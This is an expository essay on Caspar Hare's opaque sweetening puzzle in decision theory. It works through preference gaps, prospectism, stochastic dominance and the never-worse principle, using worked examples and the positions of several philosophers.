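# Caspar Hare's "Take the Sugar": choosing between gambles on prizes you cannot rank

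## Setting up the choice: two closed boxes and a dollar

Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010), a short paper in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, is about choosing between gambles when you cannot rank the prizes. This is a problem in decision theory, the study of what a rational agent should choose, given what the agent wants and believes. Hare, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imagines two closed boxes, one holding prize A and the other prize B. You don't know which box holds which prize, and you have no preference between the prizes. Someone then adds a dollar to one of the boxes. Hare asks whether you must take that box or may take the other one.

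Philosophers call this problem "opaque sweetening" because you can't see into the boxes and the dollar makes one of them slightly better. Two rules of choice that both seem obvious lead to opposite answers, and philosophers were still publishing arguments for each side in 2025.

### Preferring neither holiday

Suppose someone offers you a choice between a ski holiday in the Alps (A) and a beach holiday (B), all expenses paid. The philosopher Ryan Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* uses this example. You might prefer one of them. You might be indifferent, which in decision theory means that you regard them as exactly equally good, as you would two ten-dollar notes. Or you might think about it for a week and still neither prefer one nor regard them as equally good.

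Being torn like this is easy to confuse with indifference, but you can tell them apart by adding a dollar to one option. Let A+ be the ski holiday with a dollar added. You prefer A+ to A, since it is the same holiday plus some money. If you were indifferent between A and B, you would also have to prefer A+ to B, because anything better than one of two equally good options is better than the other. For example, if you are indifferent between two banknotes and someone tapes a penny to one, you will want that one. But if you are torn between the mountains and the beach, an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice.

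Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, build this test into their definition of equal value. Two things are equal in value if neither is better than the other, anything better than one is better than the other, and anything worse than one is worse than the other. By this definition the holidays are not equal in value, because A+ is better than A but not better than B.

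When you prefer neither of two options, and a small improvement to one of them doesn't make you prefer it, you have a preference gap between them. Preferences with at least one gap are incomplete. The small improvement is a sweetening, and B+ is the beach holiday with the same dollar added. Hare's full pattern is then:

- You prefer A+ to A, and B+ to B.
- You have a gap between A and B, between A+ and B, and between A and B+.

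Unlike indifference, gaps are not transitive. If you are indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, then you are indifferent between x and z. But there is a gap between A+ and B, and another between B and A, yet there is none between A+ and A, because A+ is plainly better.

Hare notes that the attitude can be turbulent, a "tortured ambivalence", and Bales and colleagues give an example of this. A flood is about to reach your mother in her garden, and an avalanche is about to reach your father, who is out picking mushrooms. You can save only one. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to the relatives of flood victims but not to the relatives of avalanche victims. You would rather have the counselling, but that doesn't mean you should save your father. They also give a more mundane example, a choice between bowling and a picnic, in which the tram fare to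 the picnic goes up by ten cents and you are no closer to a decision. The mundane example is probably better evidence, because nobody can attribute the lack of a preference to horror at the choice.

A gap between two kinds of thing covers only some rates of exchange between them. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves the two for quite different reasons. She can't decide whether to give up two marbles for four matchsticks. She still can't decide when offered five matchsticks, though she would rather get five than four. But she would readily give up one matchstick for a hundred marbles. A sweetening therefore leaves two options unranked only if it is small enough to stay within the gap. For many people, a dollar on top of an Alpine holiday is small enough, but ten thousand dollars probably isn't.

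### Why expected utility theory gives no verdict

Completeness, an axiom of standard decision theory, rules out gaps. It requires that for any two outcomes X and Y, you find X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X. If both hold, you are indifferent between them, whereas if you have a gap between them, neither holds.

The theory needs the axiom because of the way it handles risk. It assigns each outcome a number, called a utility, so that one outcome has a higher number than another exactly when you prefer it. To evaluate a gamble, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results to get the gamble's expected utility. If the ski holiday has a utility of 100 for you and the beach holiday 80, a fair coin toss between them has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90. The rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility.

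With a gap, no such numbers exist. The proof in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* takes three lines. Write u(A) for the utility of A, and so on:

1. You don't prefer A to B, and you don't prefer B to A, so neither number is larger than the other: u(A) = u(B).
2. You prefer A+ to A, so u(A+) > u(A), and therefore u(A+) > u(B).
3. But you don't prefer A+ to B, so u(A+) cannot be larger than u(B), which contradicts line 2.

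The problem arises, as Bales and colleagues point out, because of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Numerical utilities therefore can't represent prizes that you cannot rank. Without utilities to multiply by the probabilities, the theory neither recommends one gamble over another nor rates them as equally good.

### Whether a rational person can have gaps

A defender of the standard theory can answer that rational people have complete preferences, so you are at fault and should finish forming yours.

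The history of the completeness axiom doesn't give that answer enough support. Doody observes in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that theorists, starting with von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944, have often assumed completeness because it is mathematically convenient, not because they had shown that reason requires it. Many philosophers think reason doesn't require it. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate the usual reason with someone who could become a lawyer or a poet. Law pays better, poetry is more fulfilling, and the person has no exact rate at which to trade pay against fulfilment. Such values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, called insensitivity to small improvements the "mark of incommensurability".

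The philosopher Ruth Chang adds a fourth relation, "on a par", to "better", "worse" and "equally good". Doody separates her claim from the one the puzzle depends on. Parity is a relation between the values of things, whereas a preference gap is a state of mind, which you can be in without any theory about what makes holidays good. In *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, Schoenfield (2014) holds that both parity and incomplete preferences call for a new decision theory.

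Bales and colleagues also argue from the limits of our minds. Actions have infinitely many possible outcomes, a person can carry out only finitely many computations in a lifetime, and no one can be rationally required to do the impossible. This argument seems weaker. It shows that you will lack some preferences, but not that you will lack one between these two holidays, which you have all week to think about.

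Other philosophers deny that there are real examples of gaps. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, who discuss comparisons in general and not only preferences, attribute the apparent examples to vagueness. In their view, people say that one thing is not at least as good as another when they are entitled to say only that it is not *definitely* at least as good. The three also suspect that standards shift in some of the examples. Many pairs of things are "equally good" in a loose sense, but introducing a dollar moves us to a stricter sense, in which the two holidays may never have been equal.

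Francis and Gustafsson think it "far from clear" that gaps are rational. Lederman calls denying their rationality the "nuclear option". If no rational person has gaps, Hare's puzzle never arises. The rest of the discussion assumes that some gaps are rational.

### The two boxes

Hare sets up his case as a game. Another player shows you two opaque boxes, a coin, a dollar and the two prizes. The player tosses the coin to decide which prize goes into which box, but you don't see the result. Then the player tosses the coin again to decide which box gets the dollar, and you watch the dollar go in. You may keep one box and its contents.

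The box with the dollar is the sweetened box, and the other is the plain box. Because a separate toss places the dollar, seeing where it goes gives you no clue about which box holds which prize. That leaves you with two possibilities, which decision theorists call states. The ski holiday is in the sweetened box if the first toss came up heads, say, and the beach holiday is there if it came up tails. Each state has a probability of 0.5, and nothing you do now can change how the coin landed.

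| Two boxes | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sweetened box | A+ | B+ |
| Take the plain box | B | A |

The sweetening can be any amount that still leaves you unable to rank the two holidays; Doody tells the same story with twenty dollars. But it matters that the boxes are closed. If someone offered you the two holidays openly, with a dollar attached to one, you would be choosing between two prizes you cannot rank, and neither choice would be a mistake. With the boxes closed, you are choosing between two gambles, and a rule for choosing between prizes doesn't yet settle how to choose between gambles.

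### The one box

Hare compares this game with another. In the simplified version by Bales and colleagues, there is only one box, and a coin toss has decided whether it holds the ski holiday or the beach holiday. You don't know which it holds. You can take the box with a dollar, or the box alone.

| One box | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the box and the dollar | A+ | B+ |
| Take the box alone | A | B |

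Here you must take the dollar, because you get the same holiday with or without it.

An option's prospect is the list of its possible outcomes and their probabilities, regardless of the state in which each outcome occurs. The two games offer the same prospects. Taking the sweetened box or the single box with the dollar gives you a 0.5 chance of A+ and a 0.5 chance of B+. Taking the plain box or the single box alone gives you a 0.5 chance of A and a 0.5 chance of B. The difference between the games appears when you compare the options state by state.

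| | Two boxes | One box |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect with the dollar | A+ (0.5), B+ (0.5) | A+ (0.5), B+ (0.5) |
| Prospect without the dollar | A (0.5), B (0.5) | A (0.5), B (0.5) |
| Comparison if heads | A+ against B: a gap | A+ against A: you prefer A+ |
| Comparison if tails | B+ against A: a gap | B+ against B: you prefer B+ |

In the one-box game you know that you will prefer what the dollar option gives you, however the coin landed, but in the two-box game you know that you won't prefer it either way.

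The two games differ only in the order of two entries. Swapping A and B in the bottom row of the two-box table gives the one-box table. The swap doesn't matter to someone with complete preferences. The person who valued the holidays at 100 and 80 values the unsweetened option at 90 in both games, because 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 100 equals 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80. (This assumes that a ski holiday after heads is the same prize as a ski holiday after tails, and that you don't care about the coin itself.) If your preferences have gaps, you can't calculate such a total, and you have to decide whether the order of the entries matters.

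Hare returned to the puzzle in a 2013 book, The Limits of Kindness, with lives in place of holidays. In the case, as the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it, rowing left will save a stranded person in three hours, and rowing right will save a different person in two and a half. You don't know who is where. You have no preference between saving one and saving the other, and half an hour's difference isn't enough to give you one. The half-hour plays the same role as the dollar. The one-box game also has a counterpart, in which both routes lead to the same person, one route is faster, and someone else is beyond your reach. Then you should obviously take the faster route. The two-box question is whether you should also take it when the routes lead to different people, and Hare's answers about rescue in the book depend on it.

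### The two verdicts

Everyone agrees that you may take the sweetened box, but they disagree about whether you may take the plain one instead. One view is that you must take the sweetened box and that leaving the dollar behind is irrational. This follows if the prospects of your options settle what you may choose, as they do under Hare's rule of prospectism and the older principle of stochastic dominance. The other view is that you may take either box. This follows from the never-worse principle, which compares the outcomes state by state.

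Hare gives two arguments for each verdict and leans cautiously towards the first. In the book he calls the choice between the theories behind them "a difficult, open problem" but favours the same verdict. Schoenfield, like Bales and colleagues, defends principles that permit you to take the plain box. Francis and Gustafsson side with Hare, though they ask whether you must *prefer* the gamble with the dollar, while Hare asks which box you may take. With only two boxes on offer, if you are rationally required to prefer one, you are also rationally required to take it.

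## Choosing by the odds of each prize: why you must take the dollar

### Prospectism as a procedure

You have no utilities for the two holidays, so under Hare's rule, prospectism, you consider every set of utilities that fits the preferences you do have. Each set represents a completion, which is a full ranking that keeps all your preferences and fills the gaps consistently. On one completion you prefer the ski holiday, on another the beach holiday, and on a third you are indifferent. The utilities also settle how strongly you prefer one holiday to the other. But every completion ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, because you already have those preferences.

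The procedure has three steps:

1. List the completions of your preferences.
2. On each completion, calculate the expected utility of every option.
3. Permit an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one completion.

In an open choice, someone offers you A+, A or B, and you can see which is which. Suppose the dollar is worth 1. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, then A+ is worth 11 and comes top. If A is worth 4 and B is worth 10, then A+ is worth 5 and B comes top. A never comes top, because A+ is always worth 1 more. So you may take A+ or B, but not A. This seems right for a single choice, though Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, objects that being free to take either can lead to a sure loss over a series of choices.

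Now close the boxes and use the same two completions.

| Completion | Take the sweetened box | Take the plain box |
|---|---|---|
| A = 10, B = 4 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 5 = 8 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 |
| A = 4, B = 10 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 11 = 8 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 |

The sweetened box wins by 1 both times. Other completions give the same verdict, by a short proof in Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*. Subtract the plain box's expected utility from the sweetened box's, and you get

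0.5 × [u(A+) − u(A)] + 0.5 × [u(B+) − u(B)].

Both bracketed terms are positive on every completion, so the plain box never ranks highest and you are not permitted to take it. How A compares with B makes no difference, because each box is equally likely to contain A or B.

The statistician I. J. Good, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosophers Isaac Levi and Paul Weirich, among others, had proposed similar rules before Hare. These rules all favour the sweetened box, and Doody notes that among economists such views are "nearly the only game in town". But someone who thinks you may take the plain box can treat this result as a reason to reject them all. Hare therefore also argues, without relying on prospectism, that you must take the sweetened box.

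### Whether the dollar is a reason

One of Hare's arguments relies on the principle that it is irrational to do what you have no reason to do when you have a reason to do something else. You have a reason to choose the sweetened box over the plain one, because you know you will get a dollar with it, but you know of nothing that favours the plain box over the sweetened one. The plain box might hold the ski holiday, but so might the sweetened one.

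Bales and colleagues accept the principle about reasons but deny that it applies here. They say that preferring to have the dollar could mean two things. It could mean preferring any outcome with the dollar to any outcome without it, which is false of you because you don't prefer A+ to B. It could also mean preferring to have the dollar if other things are equal. That is true of you, but you know that other things are not equal, because whichever holiday comes with the dollar, you give up the other one to get it.

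They support this with a case called Two Charitable Boxes. Your house and everything in it has burnt down, and a charity offers you a voucher for one of two clothes shops. One sells suits, which might help you get promoted, and the other sells casual clothes, which you can wear at home and on the beach. You can't rank the two vouchers. The charity tossed a coin to decide which voucher to put in which of two closed boxes, and it added a dollar to one box. If the coin landed heads, the charity also put a suit in each box. You would very much prefer the casual voucher plus a suit to anything that includes the suit-shop voucher, since you could then dress comfortably most of the time and still impress your bosses at the monthly meeting.

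| Two Charitable Boxes | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sweetened box | Suit-shop voucher, suit, dollar | Casual voucher, dollar |
| Take the plain box | Casual voucher, suit | Suit-shop voucher |

You should take the plain box, because only it gives you a chance of the outcome you want most. But if you counted your reasons item by item, you would have to take the sweetened box by Hare's reasoning, because each box gives you a 0.5 chance of either voucher and a 0.5 chance of a suit, and the sweetened box adds a dollar. Bales and colleagues conclude that you can't count each item in an outcome as a separate reason. In Hare's game, they say, your reasons have to come from the four whole outcomes A, A+, B and B+.

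This is a good objection to counting items, but it does not count against prospectism, which evaluates whole outcomes. Suppose the suit-shop voucher is worth 10 and the casual voucher 4, a suit adds only 2 to the suit-shop voucher, and the casual voucher with a suit is worth 50. The sweetened box then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 5 = 9, and the plain box 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30. Item-by-item counting goes wrong because the value of the suit depends on which voucher you get with it. In Hare's game, the dollar is a small improvement to either holiday, so this problem does not arise.

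Francis and Gustafsson give a version of the argument that survives the objection better. They return to their choice between law and poetry, and sweeten one option with an extra dollar of salary. Suppose law pays $100,000 and poetry $30,000. The plain option makes you a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The sweetened option makes you a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with the extra dollar either way. Fulfilment favours the sweetened option on heads and the plain option on tails, by the same amount and with the same probability, so it favours neither overall. Pay favours the plain option by $69,999 on heads and the sweetened option by $70,001 on tails, so it favours the sweetened option overall. Unlike Hare, they don't have to say that nothing favours the plain option. Both careers have attractions, but these balance out across the two states, leaving only the extra dollar.

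An opponent who still refuses to add up pay separately from fulfilment needs a reason, such as pay being worth more to you in one career than in the other, and the example contains no such reason.

Doody defends Hare's argument in another way, by imagining that someone asks you to justify your choice. If you took the sweetened box, you can say that you knew you would get a dollar. If you took the plain box, you can't justify that by saying it might have held the beach holiday, because the sweetened box might have held it too. You also can't justify it by saying you knew your prize would be no worse than the other one, since you knew the same about the sweetened box. If the beach holiday is in fact in the plain box, everything good about the beach is a reason to take that box, but you don't *have* that reason while the box is closed.

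This also answers the complaint about giving up a holiday to get the dollar, since you give up a holiday whichever box you take. But the defence assumes that you may take an option only if you can say something for it that you can't say for the alternative. Someone who thinks it is enough that your choice gives you nothing worse won't accept that. Doody ultimately rejects prospectism because, in a variant called Pay or Roll, there is something to say for the option that prospectism forbids.

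### The one-box argument and a loaded die

Hare's other argument uses the one-box game. It has three premises:

1. In the one-box game, you must take the box with the dollar.
2. The options in the two-box game have the same prospects as the options in the one-box game.
3. The prospects of your options determine which of them you may choose.

It follows that you must take the sweetened box in the two-box game. The argument is valid, and the first two premises are hard to deny, so the dispute is about premise 3. Expected utility theory conforms to that premise, but Bales and colleagues reject it. They think a rational person may treat the two games differently, because the games differ when you compare the options state by state.

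They also object that the odds make a difference to prospectism but not to the intuition about one box. Replace the coin with a die. In the one-box game, the box holds the ski holiday if the die landed on six and the beach holiday otherwise. You must still take the dollar. In the two-box game, the ski holiday is in the sweetened box if the die landed on six, and otherwise the beach holiday is there. With the same utilities as before, the results are:

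| Game with the die | With the dollar | Without the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| One box, A = 10, B = 4 | 1/6 × 11 + 5/6 × 5 = 6 | 1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × 4 = 5 |
| One box, A = 4, B = 10 | 1/6 × 5 + 5/6 × 11 = 10 | 1/6 × 4 + 5/6 × 10 = 9 |
| Two boxes, A = 10, B = 4 | 1/6 × 11 + 5/6 × 5 = 6 | 1/6 × 4 + 5/6 × 10 = 9 |
| Two boxes, A = 4, B = 10 | 1/6 × 5 + 5/6 × 11 = 10 | 1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × 4 = 5 |

With one box, the dollar option is still better by 1 on both completions. With two boxes, the plain box is better by 3 on one completion and the sweetened box is better by 5 on the other, so prospectism permits taking either box.

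A defender of prospectism can say that this is the right result. The sweetened box now probably holds the beach holiday and the plain box probably holds the ski holiday, so the choice approaches an open choice between B+ and A. Everyone agrees that you may take either, so the requirement to take the dollar must stop applying somewhere between even odds and certainty.

However, you must take the dollar only when the odds are close to even. Let p be the probability that the sweetened box holds the ski holiday, and let A and B be the dollar values of the ski holiday and the other holiday. The sweetened box's expected value is then higher by 1 + (2p − 1) × (A − B). If A and B differ by at most 6 on any completion, you must take the sweetened box only when p is between 5/12 and 7/12. But the gap between two holidays is probably much wider than six dollars. If they can differ by up to 1,000, p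 has to be between 0.4995 and 0.5005, so even a very slightly biased coin would mean you no longer have to take the dollar.

Bales and colleagues infer that the one-box verdict comes from comparing outcomes state by state and so does not support premise 3. This seems correct. Hare's argument is still valid, but its defenders need another reason to think that only prospects matter.

### Stochastic dominance

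The usual reason comes from a principle that theorists accepted long before anyone discussed opaque boxes. Francis and Gustafsson introduce it with a bet on a fair coin. One gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the other pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second gamble does better if the coin lands tails. But compare your chances of getting at least a given amount:

| Chance of getting | $4 or $2 | $1 or $3 |
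|---|---|---|
| At least $1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least $2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| At least $3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least $4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first gamble gives you at least as good a chance as the second at every level and a better chance at two of them, so it stochastically dominates the second. According to the principle of stochastic dominance, you must prefer it.

The same test works for the two boxes if you compare outcomes instead of amounts of money. B+ doesn't count as at least as good as A, because you cannot rank the two.

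| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | Sweetened box | Plain box |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A+ | 0.5 | 0 |
| B+ | 0.5 | 0 |

You must prefer the sweetened box because it stochastically dominates the plain one, and you can show this without completions or utilities. With the die, neither box dominates, since the plain box gives you a better chance of the ski holiday and the sweetened box gives you a better chance of the beach.

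Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* uses a choice between two cafés to show that this test needs correcting when preferences have gaps. Inga wants good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere, and can't rank one against the other. The Percolator gives her both with probability 2/3, but with probability 1/3 it is closed and she gets neither. Quixote's gives her a 1/3 chance of both, a 1/3 chance of good coffee only and a 1/3 chance of a relaxed atmosphere only. Each café therefore gives her a 2/3 chance of good coffee and a 2/3 chance of a relaxed atmosphere, but the Percolator gives her a better chance of getting both. The Percolator dominates by the usual test, but if finding it closed would ruin her day, she should go to Quixote's.

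A gamble passes Russell's corrected test against another if you can pair off their possible outcomes, probability for probability, so that each outcome of the first is at least as good as its partner. The Percolator fails because nothing at Quixote's is as bad as a closed café. The sweetened box passes because you can pair its 0.5 chance of A+ with the plain box's 0.5 chance of A, and its 0.5 chance of B+ with the plain box's 0.5 chance of B.

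This pairing matches what one box would give you on heads with what the other would give you on tails. Opponents think you should compare outcomes only within the same state. Bader (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance and Opaque Sweetening*, argues for using stochastic dominance even when you can't rank some of the outcomes. He asks why comparing within a state is ever a good method. An example from Bales and colleagues shows that it sometimes isn't. You hear an air-raid siren and reason that you will either die in the raid or survive, and that either way you would rather not spend the time in an uncomfortable shelter. This reasoning is bad because going to the shelter makes death less likely.

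Comparing outcomes within states works only when your choice doesn't change how likely the states are. The two outcomes you compare in each state are then equally probable. Bader thinks this equal probability makes the comparison legitimate, and that it doesn't matter whether the outcomes belong to the same state. If Bader is right, you may also compare a 0.5 chance of A+ on heads with a 0.5 chance of A on tails.

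Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, call stochastic dominance one of the most widely accepted principles in decision theory. They note that it allows many attitudes to risk, including some that expected utility theory rules out. They therefore count its conflict with the never-worse principle as a strong argument against the never-worse principle. The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti found a very similar conflict in 2008, two years before Hare's paper. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), which proposes stochastic dominance as a general decision theory, endorses its implication for Hare's case.

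But the principle became widely accepted mostly through cases with complete preferences, where it doesn't conflict with comparing outcomes state by state. Opponents can keep it for those cases and reject it where preferences have gaps. To persuade them, you would have to derive the verdict about the boxes from cases without gaps.

### The coin-flip argument

Francis and Gustafsson try to do this. They call you coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if you don't care which comes with heads and which with tails. In the holiday case, this means you don't care whether you get the ski holiday on heads and the beach holiday on tails, or the other way round.

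If you are coin-flip indifferent between the holidays, you must take the sweetened box. Add a third gamble to Hare's game, in which the holidays in the plain box change places:

| | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | A+ | B+ |
| Plain box, swapped | A | B |
| Plain box | B | A |

You prefer the sweetened box to the swapped plain box, because it is a dollar better in each state. You are indifferent between the swapped plain box and the actual plain box. So you must prefer the sweetened box to the actual plain box.

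The difficult part is to show that you must be coin-flip indifferent between two holidays you can't rank. Francis and Gustafsson use three premises:

- **Transitivity.** If you find X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then you find X at least as good as Z. (Gaps themselves are not transitive, but the premise is only about "at least as good".)
- **The sure-thing principle.** If two gambles give the same outcome in some states, you can ignore those states when you compare the gambles.
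- **Indifference to swaps without gaps.** If one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect you care about, you are coin-flip indifferent between them.

They then bring in an outcome C that is worse than both prizes in every respect. Their example is an apple, an orange and poison. For the holidays, C could be a week at home with the flu. By the premise about swaps, you are coin-flip indifferent between the ski holiday and the flu, and also between the beach holiday and the flu. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

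| | State 1 (1/3) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | C | B | A |
| Gamble 3 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 4 | B | A | C |

1. Gambles 1 and 2 both give B in state 2, so you can ignore that state. What remains is a swap of A and C. You are indifferent between the two gambles.
2. Gambles 2 and 3 both give A in state 3. What remains is a swap of B and C, so you are indifferent again.
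3. Gambles 3 and 4 both give B in state 1. What remains is a swap of A and C, and you are indifferent.
4. By transitivity, you are indifferent between gambles 1 and 4.
5. Gambles 1 and 4 both give C in state 3. Ignore that state, and what remains is a swap of A and B. So you are coin-flip indifferent between the two holidays.

Together, the first three steps swap two holidays that you can't rank, even though each step swaps a holiday and the flu, which you can rank.

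Francis and Gustafsson expect the objection that the premise about swaps already assumes most of the conclusion. They reply that the challenge to stochastic dominance came from cases where you cannot rank some of the prizes, and this premise applies only where you can rank them all. To reject it, you would have to give up almost all reasoning from probabilities.

Another worry is that the argument undermines its own assumption that you can't rank the two holidays. If you don't care whether the ski holiday replaces the flu on heads or on tails, presumably it is better than the flu by the same amount either way. The same goes for the beach holiday, so it might seem that you could rank the holidays by how much better each is than the flu. Francis and Gustafsson answer that these amounts need not lie on a single scale. For example, an apple and an orange are both better than poison, but you can't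 work out from this how the apple compares with the orange.

Anyone who thinks you may take the plain box has to reject one of the three premises. Rejecting the premise about swaps is very hard to defend, since you would no longer have to be indifferent between winning a holiday on heads and winning the same holiday on tails. The sure-thing principle has well-known critics, who defend a pattern of choices, described by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953, that violates it. But rejecting it here fits badly with the opponents' own method of comparing gambles state by state, since a state in which both gambles give the same outcome shouldn't count for either.

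An opponent's remaining option is to reject transitivity. They can accept the indifference in each of the first three steps and still insist on a preference gap between gambles 1 and 4, because in states 1 and 2 those gambles give holidays that you can't rank. Francis and Gustafsson admit that transitivity may be less compelling for people with preference gaps, and that one argument for it assumes complete preferences, but they still find it more compelling than the never-worse principle.

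## Choosing by comparing the boxes state by state: why you may take either

### The never-worse principle as a procedure

Rejecting transitivity is a lot to give up for the freedom to leave a dollar behind, so you need a good reason to think you may take the plain box. The usual reason comes from the never-worse principle, which ignores prospects and compares the options one state at a time:

1. List the states, making sure that your choice doesn't affect how likely they are.
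2. In each state, ask whether you prefer what another option would have given you.
3. If the answer is no in every state, you may take the option.

With two boxes, you can't rank the prizes against each other in either state, so you may take either box. In the one-box game, taking the box alone fails the state-by-state test.

Probabilities play no part in this, so a slightly biased coin doesn't change the verdict, whereas under prospectism it can.

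Hare states the principle for two options and calls it Recognition, while Bales and colleagues state it for any number and call it Competitiveness. Both versions only give permissions, whereas others are about what you must prefer. Often the principle gives no permission at all. If you can bet a dollar on heads or not bet, each option is worse than the other in one state, so the principle doesn't apply. You would still need a decision theory, and the principle is a test for that theory to pass.

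### Deferring to your informed self

Hare gives two arguments that you may take either box. The first is that you already know you don't prefer the contents of either box to those of the other, and when you have no preference between two things, you may take either. This is little more than the never-worse principle itself, so his case depends mostly on the second argument. If you could look inside the boxes, you would have no preference between them and would think it fine to take the plain one. You know this now, and surely you may defer to someone who wants what you want and knows more.

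Francis and Gustafsson reply that deferring to your informed self is sometimes a mistake. Suppose you will get the ski holiday for certain, and a coin decides which of two gambles includes the dollar:

| | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar on heads | A+ | A |
| Dollar on tails | A | A+ |

You should be indifferent between these gambles now, since each gives you an even chance of the dollar, even though you won't be once you see the coin. So you can't always adopt an attitude just because you know you'll have it once you're informed.

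Deferring only about which attitudes you will have, and not about which you will lack, doesn't help, because in this case you know you will have a preference one way or the other, and you would still be wrong to have one now. You also can't always defer when your informed self's attitude would settle what to choose. Suppose it costs $2 to bet on a coin toss, and a correct bet pays $3. Your informed self would certainly prefer one of the two bets to not betting, but each bet loses 50 cents on average, and you may well be required not to bet.

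A narrower kind of deference is consistent with these examples. You could defer only when you know exactly which attitude you will have towards two particular options, whether that is a preference for the first, a preference for the second, indifference or a gap. You would then defer about Hare's two boxes, where you know that you will have a gap, but not about the dollar on heads or tails, where you don't know which way your preference will go. Doody describes defenders of the never-worse principle as thinking in roughly this way. But the narrower rule also gives you a gap between the two boxes even before anyone adds the dollar, when, according to the coin-flip argument, you must be indifferent. The rule is coherent, but it won't persuade anyone who accepts that argument.

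### Deferentialism

Hare turns the idea of deference into a full theory, deferentialism. Prospectism uses one completion at a time for the whole calculation, but deferentialism lets you use a different one in each state. It permits an option if some such mixture of completions gives that option the highest expected utility. The completions must share a scale, which you can set by fixing the utilities of two outcomes, say 0 for staying at home and 1 for staying at home with a dollar.

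Suppose A = 4 and B = 10 if the coin landed heads, and A = 10 and B = 4 if it landed tails. The plain box then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, and the sweetened box has 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5. If the two completions are swapped, the sweetened box has an expected utility of 11 and the plain box has 4. You may take either because each has the higher expected utility under one of these assignments.

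But mixing completions permits too much. Lederman considers offering Mira, his collector of marbles and matchsticks, a coin toss in which she wins a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses one on tails. The toss doesn't affect her marbles, so it involves no gaps in her preferences. Suppose we evaluate heads using a completion on which a matchstick is worth 0.001, and tails using one on which it is worth 0.999. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.999 = −0.4495, so deferentialism permits her to refuse it, even if she is neutral about risk.

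The never-worse principle doesn't have this consequence, because if the coin lands heads, Mira prefers what the toss gives her. The principle may be right even if deferentialism is wrong. Bales and colleagues like much about deferentialism, but they defend only the never-worse principle.

### The analogy with dominance

Bales and colleagues start from ordinary dominance reasoning: if an option is at least as good as the alternative in every state, and better in some state, you must take it. They then consider a choice in which this rule is silent:

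| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | A+ | A+ |
| Option 2 | A | B |

You can't rank A+ against B, so option 1 isn't at least as good in state 2. But Bales and colleagues think you must take it anyway. To explain why, they replace "at least as good" with "not worse". The resulting rule is stricter and says you must take an option that is never worse and sometimes better. They regard this rule as a simpler and more compelling part of the same idea.

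The stricter rule is probably false. If state 2 has a probability of 0.999, you are very nearly making an open choice between A+ and B, and the rule still requires option 1. Doody rejects it partly for this reason in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*. Francis and Gustafsson show that it also makes your preferences go round in a circle:

| | State 1 (1/3) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
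| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in state 1, and there are gaps in the other two states, so you must prefer gamble 1. Likewise, you must prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3 because of state 2, and gamble 3 to gamble 1 because of state 3, even though all three gambles have the same prospect.

The never-worse principle doesn't produce this circle, since it never requires a preference. But it can't rely on the stricter rule for support, and Doody argues that the analogy with ordinary dominance doesn't support it either. Ordinarily, you may take an option that is at least as good as the alternative in every state for one of two reasons. If it is also better in some state, you should take it. If the two are equally good in every state, they are the same in everything that matters, so you may take either. The second reason doesn't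 apply when two options are each never worse than the other because of gaps. A gap is not indifference, so the sweetened box and the plain box needn't be the same in everything that matters, and one may still have better prospects.

### Whether decision theory should ask for more than value

Schoenfield's 2014 paper offers a better argument. She thinks the point of decision theory is to help people with limited information bring about valuable outcomes. So if you know that one option is actually more valuable than the others, you must take it, and if you know that none of the others is more valuable, you may take it. You know that the prize in the sweetened box isn't more valuable than the prize in the plain box. A theory that still requires you to take the sweetened box therefore does so for the sake of something other than value. She calls this an "expected-value fetish".

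Schoenfield's argument depends on a particular view of rationality, as Doody points out with Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a clear box containing $1,000. You know that taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever the closed box contains. But evidential decision theory, a well-known version of expected utility theory, recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Doody thinks this recommendation is wrong. But it breaks Schoenfield's rule, so she can't assume that every decision theory must respect the rule.

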